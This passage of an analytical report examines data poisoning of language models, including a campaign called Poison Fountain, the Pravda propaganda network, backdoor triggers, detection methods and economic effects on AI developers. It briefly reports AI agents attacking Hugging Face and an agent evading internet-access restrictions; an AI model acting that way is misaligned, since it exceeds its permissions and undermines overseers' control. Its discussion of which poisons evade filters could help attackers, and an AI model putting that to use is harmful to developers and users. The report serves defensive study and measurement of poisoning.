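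### The Pravda network

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools to publish huge numbers of articles. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi listed 306 web domains connected with it. Researchers widely suspect that its operators are trying to influence chatbots, since few people seem to read the sites.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. It had put 15 of the claims to each chatbot as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. Fifty-six of the 450 answers linked to Pravda articles, which shows that at least some of the material came through retrieval.

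A later study by Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and their colleagues, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2025, found much less. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated false claims and 8% referred to Pravda sites. The references appeared mostly in answers about narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that gaps in the available information explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

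The two studies used different questions, chatbots and dates, so their figures aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote and sometimes used leading prompts, which should give a higher rate than ordinary use. The later study doesn't show that the network is harmless, because a propagandist could exploit a gap in coverage. Neither study can show whether the articles changed a model through training.

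*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found only 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. Those articles are a tiny share of the whole archive, but they could be a large share of its text on a particular false story.

Most of the Pravda articles were newer than the training data of Llama 3.1 405B, the model the researchers used, so they couldn't test whether it had learned them. They tested older propaganda instead, giving the model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue the article word for word.

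The model could almost perfectly reproduce a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model failed to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages.

The RT result is good evidence that this text, or a copy of it, was in the training data. The failure with the other site is less informative, because Meta may have filtered out its pages, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them word for word, which usually takes many repetitions. Even the RT result doesn't show that the article changed the model's answers to questions about the laboratories.

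A website's design can matter as much as its content. The researchers found many pages in Common Crawl from Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media stories. The pages they checked were empty because the text appears only after a browser runs the site's code, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do. Press releases on some of the same sites didn't have this problem, and the model could reproduce one almost exactly.

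DFRLab argues that the only remedy for a model that has absorbed such material is to retrain it from scratch. In the backdoor experiments, however, further training on clean text or corrected answers often weakened the poison's effects.

Propaganda can also reach a model through more respectable pages. An earlier investigation by DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst, *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in the notes that users add to posts on X. A filter that blocks the network's domains wouldn't remove a Wikipedia sentence based on a Pravda article.

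None of these investigations measured a loss of capability, and false stories about a few political subjects give no reason to expect one.

### An accident that lasted

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing. It seems to have arisen when software digitised two scientific papers from the 1950s and joined a word in one column to words in the next. Decades later it turned up in Iranian papers, probably because scanning electron microscopy is a real technique and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" look almost the same.

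In 2025, researchers at the Queensland University of Technology gave language models passages from the old papers to see how the models would continue them. GPT-3 regularly completed them with the nonsense phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT didn't. The error was still present in the much newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The team considered Common Crawl the most likely source, though it couldn't examine the companies' training data.

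The case of "vegetative electron microscopy" is better evidence of contamination through training than anything the deliberate campaigns have produced. There was almost no correct text to counteract the phrase, because nobody had a reason to write it except by mistake. It therefore resembles a backdoor trigger, and very few documents may have been enough for models to learn it.

It also shows that an error can last without affecting much else in a model. GPT-4o could write programs and solve problems far beyond GPT-3's abilities while still making the same mistake about microscopes. A campaign could leave hundreds of such errors in a model, and the developer could still keep improving the model.

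### Surveys of organisations

Some surveys make poisoning look common. In 2025 IO, which sells software for managing information security, surveyed about 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States. It reported that 26% of their organisations had suffered data poisoning in the past year.

That figure counts what managers believed had happened. Few organisations could compare their model with one trained without the poisoned data, especially if they had bought the AI product from a vendor. Managers may also have counted failed attempts, false information that a chatbot retrieved from the web, or ordinary errors in their own data.

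Even a modest rate of mistaken answers could produce most of the total. If 5% of organisations had suffered an attack, and 22% of the rest wrongly thought they had, about 26% would have answered yes. The survey can't distinguish this from a situation in which a quarter of the organisations had been attacked. IO also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about such threats, although that doesn't make its figure wrong.

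The survey would be weak evidence about Poison Fountain even if every answer were correct. An attacker who alters a bank's fraud-detection data needs access to that one bank's systems, whereas a campaign against large language models has to affect data from all over the web. A high rate of attacks on individual companies' data wouldn't show that a web-wide campaign was working.

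## Symptoms of poisoning in released models, and tests that could detect it

Outsiders have no clean copy of a commercial model to compare with the released one, so they have to look for the signs that poisoning should leave, then consider what else could have caused them.

### Signs to look for

The signs depend on the kind of poison, and the developer can see more of them than anyone else. One sign is an older knowledge cutoff (the date after which a model has learned little or nothing from its training data).

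| Sign | Poison most likely to cause it | Who could see it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable training | Meaningless tokens in many documents | The developer | A high learning rate, faulty hardware |
| Higher loss than scaling laws predict | Large amounts of any poison | The developer, and outsiders if it publishes the figures | A changed data mixture, a poor forecast |
| Weakness in certain programming languages or topics | Faulty code, false claims | Anyone who tests them | Little training text, different priorities in post-training |
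| Odd responses to a rare string | Backdoors | The developer, or an outsider who knows the string | A string the model has hardly ever trained on |
| Older knowledge cutoff | Any poison the developer fears | Anyone | Slow releases, legal caution |
| Higher spending on cleaning | Any poison the developer tries to remove | The developer | Spam, machine-written pages |

Older cutoffs and higher spending would come from the developer's response to poison, so a developer that kept all the poison out might show both signs and still release an undamaged model.

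A developer can check whether poison has raised a large model's loss by training small models on clean text, fitting a scaling law to their losses and comparing the large model's loss with the forecast. By the earlier estimates, 1% poison that the model couldn't distinguish from clean text could put the loss 0.01 nats above the forecast, while the same share of recognisable junk would probably add too little to notice. The developer needs to measure the loss on text it knows to be clean, because a model that has learned the poison will better predict test text containing the same poison and so appear to have improved.

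A training run that breaks down is much easier to notice, and the size of the attention logits can help the developer tell whether noisy data or a high learning rate caused it. Outsiders will hear about the breakdown only if the company tells them.

A backdoor is hard to find from outside because there are so many possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token strings, and testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. The developer, however, can search its training data for strings that repeatedly appear before the same strange text. Poison Fountain's material has no trigger, so this search would not show whether that campaign had poisoned a model.

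Outsiders have a better chance of finding a weakness in one programming language or topic, since users collectively try far more things than a developer can test. But they need a way to show that the model is worse at that subject than it should be, not just bad at it.

### Capability scores through late 2026

Public test results show no general decline in released models. Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

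The last record before Poison Fountain began was GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.1 in December 2025. Up to then, the record had risen at 14.8 points a year. Over the next six months it rose at 15.0 points a year, to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

More recent models have continued the rise. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, matches Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a separate Intelligence Index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the latest scores as 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only in September, scores about 57.

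Coding results matter most for Poison Fountain, and they show no decline either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its Coding Agent Index and cost about 60% as much per task. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that the newer Astra writes cleaner code. It also reports that Sol, a cheaper model, comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test by the company Cognition. OpenAI is describing its own products, and none of these results tracks performance on a fixed coding test over a long period. The results make a collapse in coding ability very unlikely, but they can't show whether progress in coding has slowed a little.

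Comparing scores published on different dates can also suggest a decline that never happened. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index with 61 points at its release in July 2026. GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead in September but has about 57 points on the November version. Comparing the two scores would suggest that the best models had lost four points in two months, but Artificial Analysis had changed the index.

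### How large a delay the index could hide

Epoch re-estimates its scores as new test results come in. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.99 points, and a later table gives the same model 153.06. A shift in the score corresponds to a delay of

days = 365 × (shift in points) ÷ (points gained per year)

At 14 points a year, the 0.93-point revision equals 24 days of progress. A full point equals 26 days, or 24 at 15 points a year. If a campaign delayed the whole industry by less than a month, the delay would therefore be indistinguishable from the revisions.

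The uncertainty is larger for a single model. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is about three points, or more than two and a half months of progress, on either side of the estimate. A comparison of two models is probably less uncertain than their separate intervals suggest, because they are often scored on the same tests.

A straight line fitted to the scores of the 13 record-setting models from September 2024 to June 2026 rises by 14.2 points a year, and the scores are typically about a point above or below it. The table shows the last seven models.

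| Model | Released | Score | 90% interval | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9 to 152.5 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7 to 159.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 | +0.3 |
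| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | +0.5 |

GPT-5 Pro was nearly two months behind the trend line in October 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. If a model falls equally far behind in 2027, some people will probably blame poison, but a gap of that size can occur without the campaign.

A lasting slowdown would become visible as records accumulated. With the same scatter and about seven records a year, progress would have to slow by roughly a quarter to stand out after one year, or by an eighth after two. Even then, poisoning would be only one possible cause, because the pace can change a lot for reasons unrelated to bad data. Epoch found that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived.

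The delays estimated earlier from theory were about two days for 1% recognisable junk and two to six months for 1% indistinguishable poison. Two days would be far too short to show in the trend line. A delay close to six months would probably show if it affected every leading developer. If it affected only one, a competitor could set the next record and the line would hardly change.

Scores can rise even if poisoning has done some damage. If the best models would have gained 16 points in a year and poisoning reduced that gain by two, the index would still rise by 14. The trend does rule out a permanent limit on scores below the current level.

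An overall score also gives little weight to narrow subjects. If one in 10,000 test questions concerned an obscure software library, poisoning that made a model fail every such question would lower its score by at most 0.01 percentage points. The index covers only released models, so a failed training run would show up in it only as a delay, if at all.

### From crawl to release

A campaign can't affect a model whose developer collected the training data before the campaign began, so most of the record through early 2026 is irrelevant to Poison Fountain. Claude Opus 5 is more relevant. It came out on 24 July 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of May, so Anthropic could have trained it on up to five months of the campaign's output.

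Opus 5 scores 161.6 on the Epoch index, 3.9 points more than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out eight weeks earlier. It is about two points below the line of records, but this need not be a sign of damage. The line includes only models that set a record, and Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper model than Fable 5. The line also passes through the 90% interval for Opus 5, so the gap may be only measurement error.

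A company that feared poisoning might stop collecting recent web pages, which would be another of the signs. But Anthropic evidently still used material from about two months before the model's release. By contrast, the web data for Olmo 3, released late in 2025, ended in December 2024. Anthropic's model alone can't show what the industry is doing, and the company may have taken the recent material mainly from sources it trusted.

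A model with a recent training cutoff may still be trained mostly on older text. Suppose a developer adds five monthly web crawls from 2026 to a hundred older ones and weights them all equally. The new crawls would supply about 5% of the web text. If 1% of the text in those new crawls were poisoned, only about 0.05% of all the web text would be poisoned. That share would rise as the developer added newer crawls, so a model trained in 2028 would be a better test of the campaign than one released in 2026.

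### Declines with other causes

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Some symptoms looked like poisoning, such as occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces these problems to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

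One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

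A separate misconfiguration caused the stray characters by giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely. The third bug, which came from a compiler (software that translates a program into machine instructions), sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration.

The timing and location of the faults distinguish them from poisoning. Poison changes a model's parameters, so the damage should be present from the day of release and appear wherever the model runs. Sonnet 4 came out in May, but the stray characters began on 25 August and appeared only on Anthropic's own service, not on other companies' platforms. Anthropic stopped them on 2 September by reversing the change, without retraining the model. This account is Anthropic's own, but customers who used Claude on several platforms could check part of it.

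The case also shows that a developer's own tests can miss a fault. Anthropic says its evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts the success rate on those from 80% to 60%. The overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points, and a developer would need about half a million attempts from before the fault and as many from after it to see the drop clearly. A small amount of general poison could be just as hard to notice.

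In January 2026, Jamie Twiss started a debate about coding assistants with a guest article in *IEEE Spectrum*. *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (hapticpaper, 2026) summarises his argument that the main models' quality levelled off during 2025 and then seemed to slip. In his view, assistants used to fail in obvious ways, with syntax errors and crashes, but now more often wrote code that ran and gave wrong results.

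Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a program that referred to a column missing from its data, and asked them to fix the error. The program could not be properly fixed without that column. Older versions tended to point this out or add checks to the program. Twiss presents the newer versions' answers as an example of silent failure.

Poison Fountain supplies subtly wrong code, so the complaint fits its aims well. But the article appeared within days of the campaign's launch, far too early for any released model to have learned from it. *Are AI Code Assistants Getting Better or Worse* (Thompson, 2026) reports Twiss's own explanation, that companies train models on feedback from users who can't recognise bad code. If inexperienced programmers accept any program that runs, training on their reactions rewards programs that run, whether or not they are correct. The developer could test this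 by giving the model the same task before and after training on such feedback. If the fault appears only afterwards, pretraining data probably didn't cause it.

It isn't clear that assistants had got worse overall. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 software developers that winter, most of whom said AI was changing how they worked. One former sceptic guessed that Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. These are self-reports, and developers may not notice subtle errors in the code they accept. Twiss's test was small and covered one impossible request, so assistants could have become worse at admitting failure and much better at ordinary programming.

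Similar disagreements continue with newer models. In *AI #197*, Zvi considers GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. That judgement doesn't suggest poisoning, since developers constantly trade one quality for another in post-training, and users can experience the result as a decline.

### What critics found wrong with earlier tests

Public scores can't settle whether a released model was poisoned, so someone has to run experiments designed to test for it. Two critiques of poisoning research, both mainly about image classifiers, show how such experiments can mislead.

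In *Just How Toxic Is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues re-created several well-known attacks, changing one part of each experiment at a time. One attack, feature collision, slightly alters training images so that the network's internal description of them matches that of a chosen target. Another, convex polytope, surrounds the target's description with those of several poisoned images. When the team randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as developers routinely do, success rates fell to 51% for feature collision and 19% for convex polytope. An attack with a hidden trigger succeeded as little as 18% of the time on ResNet-18, a more widely used network than the one in the original tests.

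The attacks also did poorly when the attacker didn't know which network the victim used. That is the usual position of a web campaign.

The team criticised the habit of describing a dose only as a percentage. When they kept the poison at 1% and changed the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend, so two experiments with the same percentage of poison may not be comparable. The 250-document experiment avoided this mistake by varying the number of poisoned documents and the amount of clean text separately.

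In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to judging attacks by their average success rate. They tried to make a classifier give each of 100 pictures of aeroplanes each of nine wrong labels, and attempted each of these 900 attacks eight times. At a 1% poisoning rate, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked every time and 17% worked in fewer than 40% of attempts.

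The team could predict much of this difference without running an attack. They trained a classifier 100 times on clean data and recorded how often it labelled each picture correctly at each stage of training. Attacks succeeded about 94% of the time on pictures that it classified inconsistently. On pictures that it classified reliably, the success rate was as low as 47% for some wrong labels. This fits the theory of rare topics if a subject on which the model has seen little clean data behaves like a picture near the border between two classes.

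Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluations should concentrate on the targets that are hardest to poison. Those targets are a demanding test of an attack's strength, but someone who wants to embarrass a company can choose the easiest ones. The average also matters for a campaign that serves random faulty code to everyone, because such a campaign doesn't choose its targets. An experiment on Poison Fountain's material should therefore report the average damage and how the damage varies between tasks.

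Targeted attacks do not show up in a model's average performance, so the team recommends that defenders find the most vulnerable cases in advance and protect them.

### Training models on the campaign's own text

The most direct test would be a public dose-response study, in which researchers train matching models on increasing amounts of real campaign output. They could test four poison shares (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%) and compare the results with a model trained on clean data. They would add the text directly to the training data in half of the poisoned runs, and in the other half they would first run the same amount of text through public filters and add only the text that passed.

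With three model sizes and five random seeds for each combination, the study would need 135 runs. If the largest models had 7 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, each of them would need about 0.5% of the computing used to pretrain Olmo 3's largest model. At the cost per operation implied by the Olmo 3 team's $2.75 million estimate, the whole study would cost roughly $700,000. A government institute or an AI company could easily afford this, but it would be expensive for a university.

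As in the three-model experiment proposed earlier, the researchers would test coding and other skills and train some models with the faulty files removed. They should also repeat the tests after post-training and vary the amount of clean text in some runs. They would need about 25,000 independent attempts from each group of models to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 79%. They could first sort the tasks by how reliably clean models solve them, as Xu and colleagues did.

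If Poison Fountain's supporters are right, the models' programs should fail more often even at 0.01% poison, filtering should make little difference, and the damage should spread beyond coding. A sceptic would expect no measurable change below 1%, and no more harm at 1% than from removing the same files. The result could also lie in between, with the models copying the campaign's characteristic mistakes in a few programs but not getting worse at anything else.

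The filters tested earlier passed 93.6% of the campaign's code files, so the filtered and unfiltered runs might hardly differ on code. It would be more useful to test a filter that executes the programs.

The study's main weakness is its small scale. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for a short time might learn bad habits that a leading model would avoid, or miss subtle ones that a leading model would pick up. Schwarzschild and colleagues' results suggest that routine training choices can matter as much as the poison, so the study's settings should be as close to commercial ones as possible. The campaign could also change its text after the study is published, and a detailed account of which errors did the most harm would help it make that text more harmful.

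### Searching crawl archives

The existing audit of Common Crawl could check only Poison Fountain sites that people had disclosed. A better search would need site owners who already take part to keep a copy of every poisoned page they serve, with the date and the name of the crawler. Researchers could then look for those exact pages in later archives and in public training datasets.

This would give a survival rate for each stage. If owners had logged serving 10,000 pages to Common Crawl's crawler, and 6,000 of them appeared in the archive and 300 of those in a filtered dataset, the rates would be 60% and 5%. Researchers could apply these rates to an estimate of how many pages all the campaign's sites had served.

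Scanning an archive for pages that look poisoned would produce too many false alarms for investigators to pick out any real campaign pages. In a monthly crawl of some two billion pages, a detector that wrongly flagged one clean page in 1,000 would produce about two million false alarms. Searching for exact copies of a long passage avoids this problem because an innocent page is very unlikely to contain the same passage.

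Supporters would expect the search to find thousands of pages across many domains, with the number growing each month and a good share surviving the filters. Sceptics would expect it to find few pages, with no further growth once crawler operators recognise the sites. A high count would support only the claim that poison gets into training data. A low count wouldn't rule that out, because the search wouldn't cover the AI companies' private crawlers. The owners' logs would show what those crawlers fetched but not what the companies kept.

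### Comparing programming languages across cutoffs

Outsiders can run another test on released models without the developer's help. Researchers would first sample the campaign's output to learn which programming languages it contains. They would then give coding tasks in those languages, and in others that the campaign leaves alone, to models with knowledge cutoffs before and after January 2026. The estimated effect is

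effect = (change in affected languages) − (change in unaffected languages)

In an invented example, the success rate rises from 70% to 74% in the affected languages and from 60% to 67% in the others. Both groups improve, so the rising overall score would hide the fact that the affected languages gained three points less than expected.

Supporters would predict a negative effect that grows with later cutoffs and appears in models from several companies, while sceptics would predict an effect that is near zero or varies between companies with no relation to the cutoff. Researchers should also make the same comparison between two cutoffs that both precede the campaign, to measure how much the languages drift apart for ordinary reasons.

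The main weakness of comparing languages is that a model's progress can differ between them for ordinary reasons. A model that already solves 95% of tasks in a popular language has less room to improve there than in a rarer language where it solves 50%. Developers also give some languages more attention in post-training, and might work hardest on the ones the campaign attacks. Bad habits learned in one language could carry over to others, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one. If the campaign's output included every language, there would be no unaffected group for comparison.

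The test also needs many tasks. With 1,000 independent tasks per group for each model and success rates around 70%, the margin of error is nearly six percentage points either way. With 10,000, it is just under two. Giving all the models the same tasks would narrow the margin somewhat, but a loss of half a point would still be hard to establish.

### Disclosure by developers

Developers could answer many of these questions with records they probably already have. The most useful thing they could publish is a comparison of small models trained with and without recent web text, on the same number of tokens. They could also publish the gap between forecast and actual loss, the number of failed runs and their causes, and how much suspected poison they removed.

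Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same. OpenAI proposed the figure as a measure for pacing AI development, but it could also help detect poisoning.

If poison were doing serious general damage, perplexity on verified clean text should fall more slowly than forecast as recent web pages made up more of the training data. If the filters work, it should keep following the forecast. The forecast is essential because a much larger model will usually have lower perplexity even if some of its data is bad. Comparisons between models must also use the same test text and allow for any change in how the models divide text into tokens.

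A company might not want to reveal that its data was poisoned, and details of its filters would help attackers. Outside evaluators could examine its records in confidence and publish only their conclusions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did something similar for Anthropic in November 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR saw no clear shortage of data, algorithms or compute that would slow the company over the next 12 months.

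That finding is modest evidence against the idea that bad data is already stifling progress, at least at one company. However, METR was assessing how fast AI research was accelerating, and it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Developers would probably raise the same objection to an assessment of poisoning, so the evaluators would need permission to publish at least the difference in scores between models trained with and without the recent web text.

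## Economic evidence: from weaker models to a failing industry

An AI company can waste months on a bad training run and still gain customers that year. Proof that data poisoning had weakened several models would therefore not show that weaker models would ruin the industry.

A reasonable definition of industry collapse is that the combined revenue and investment of the largest AI developers fall by at least half and stay that low for two years. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the definition excludes the failure of a single company, whose customers could move to a competitor, and a stock-market crash that leaves sales intact.

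Poisoning could cause such a collapse only if it affected new models at several large developers at around the same time, and did so much damage that those models were hardly better than the ones already on sale. The developers would then have to fail to repair the damage for a long time, and customers or investors would have to withdraw faster than the companies could cut their costs.

### What developers can fall back on

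New poison can't damage a model that a company has already trained. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that customers could keep using Anthropic's current models when the company postponed the training of its next one in November 2026. A developer whose new model turns out badly can likewise keep selling the old one, although it will gradually lose value as competitors release better models.

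The developer can also restart training from a version saved before the suspect data went in. If it distrusts the whole run, it can train again on text collected before 2026. With its newer chips and training methods, the new model should still be much better than one from 2025. Without retrieval, though, the model would know little about recent subjects.

Developers would have difficulty knowing how far back to go. Anthropic uses its models to help build their successors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged to investors a model could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". If a poisoned model had written some of the next model's training text and graded its answers, the developer would have to find and redo that work as well as go back to an old web archive. For Poison Fountain, at least, models and data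 from before 2026 would still be a safe starting point.

### What a repair would cost

The leading companies don't publish the cost of a single training run. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic mentions only "weeks or months" and many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

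Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Grandhi's *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (2026). That leaves at most $6.5 billion for all its training runs and experiments in those six months. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter, which would be $34 billion over six months at that pace. These figures are interim and probably unaudited.

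The table uses them to estimate what poisoning might cost Anthropic. The screening price is an assumption, and the delays and penalties come from the earlier theoretical estimates.

| Response to poisoning | Estimated cost | Share of six months' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Have an AI model screen 15 trillion tokens once, at $1 per million | $15 million | 0.04% |
| Train on 1% more text, to offset 1% recognisable junk | Up to $65 million every six months | 0.2% |
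| Repeat six months of training and experiments | Up to $6.5 billion once | 19% |
| Use 2.26 times as much compute, to offset 1% poison that the model can't distinguish from clean text | Up to $8.2 billion every six months | 24% |

The last figure is probably too high, because it applies a penalty for the largest training runs to all of the company's research. Still, an extra cost of 24% of revenue would turn Anthropic's profit into a substantial loss, since its adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. But the company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to cover that cost for about eight years. Repeating six months of work would cost less than 1% of the nearly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing.

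Cleaning and retraining are therefore affordable, but a delayed model also delays sales. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to about $17 billion in the third. If all of that growth came from better models, and poisoning had delayed them by three months, third-quarter revenue would have been over $5 billion lower. Much of the growth probably came from new customers who would have signed up anyway, which would make the loss smaller. But a developer could also lose existing customers if its competitors weren't delayed.

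### The interruptions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted work on new models in 2026 for safety and security reasons. These interruptions are a rough natural experiment, because a delayed model is also the most a poisoning campaign could realistically achieve in the short term.

| Interruption | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks | Revenue up about 50% in the third quarter |
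| OpenAI pauses more training and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | $15 billion raised, about half of what OpenAI first sought |
| Anthropic discloses a delay in pretraining, 2 November | More than a month | Share sale raised $81 billion on 19 November |
| Anthropic moves pretraining from November to January | At least six weeks | Shares up 15.9% on the day of the announcement |

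OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported the length of the pause at the time. In late September, OpenAI stopped most training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time, and had to weigh the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

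OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relies on CNBC's unnamed sources. The quarter ended on 30 September, so the figure covers the August pause but almost none of the period after the shelving.

The funding round, which came later, valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, 47% more than in March. But the company had first hoped to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, or $1.5 trillion according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes the smaller target to doubts about whether the industry can sustain its spending on data centres, and doesn't mention the shelved model.

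Before Anthropic's share sale, some investors also cut their valuations of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after it disclosed some of its finances (Cyprus Mail, *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO*, 2026). The sale was still the largest on record. In a November filing, Anthropic put its annual revenue run rate at $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026). A run rate projects revenue from a short recent period over a whole year, so it is a weaker measure than actual revenue. Anthropic also warned in the filing that growth may slow.

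Anthropic's shares rose on 30 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is poor evidence that investors welcome delays. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company hasn't confirmed the rumours, but they could have pushed up the price.

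It is also too early to see most of the effects. A model whose pretraining slips from November to January would have earned nothing in 2026 anyway. Anthropic can also end its pause whenever it chooses, whereas investors wouldn't know whether or when a company would recover from poisoning.

Anthropic's third quarter may be a better guide to how weaker models affect sales. Revenue had more than doubled in each of the two previous quarters, but it grew by only about 45% in the third. Zvi links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. It may also have had other causes. In August, Anthropic cut off customers for breaking its rules, and they had supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue that year. If Zvi is right, though, customers respond to differences in model quality within months.

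Customers kept buying AI. The two companies' combined revenue rose 47% in the same quarter, from about $18 billion to $27 billion. A weak model at one company mainly helps its competitors. A campaign that poisoned every company's models equally wouldn't give customers this reason to switch, so revenue would fall only if they bought less AI or moved to cheaper models.

### Why a stall of years would be different

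The argument that the industry is fragile starts with how much the companies have already committed to spend on growth. Anthropic's cloud contracts alone total about $450 billion over seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of them. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at the third quarter's pace. If it had to pay the full $900 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe $90 billion a year, more than its current revenue.

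If revenue merely stopped growing, Anthropic would then be $22 billion short each year before paying its staff and other costs. Those costs were about $8 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the total shortfall would be about $38 billion a year. The cash it held in June plus the proceeds of the share sale would cover that for about five and a half years. This is only a rough guide, because the real payments won't be even and the company could cut costs or rent out spare computers. But it suggests a six-week delay would be trivial for Anthropic, while a stall of several years could put it out of business.

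OpenAI has less room to absorb losses. Its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. The $137 billion it raised in March and November equals about three years of losses at that rate, though an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent.

Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, and many of its customers have no long-term contract. That could mean the company would lose most of its revenue if it stopped improving its models. But customers may switch to the newest model simply because it is available, and might have kept paying for the previous one if nothing better had come out.

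How much a stall would hurt the leading AI companies depends on what competitors can offer. WPXI reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Grandhi says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up with the leading commercial ones. If the leaders stalled for a year, customers might be able to get similar quality elsewhere for much less money. The leaders' revenue could then fall sharply while people used as much AI as before.

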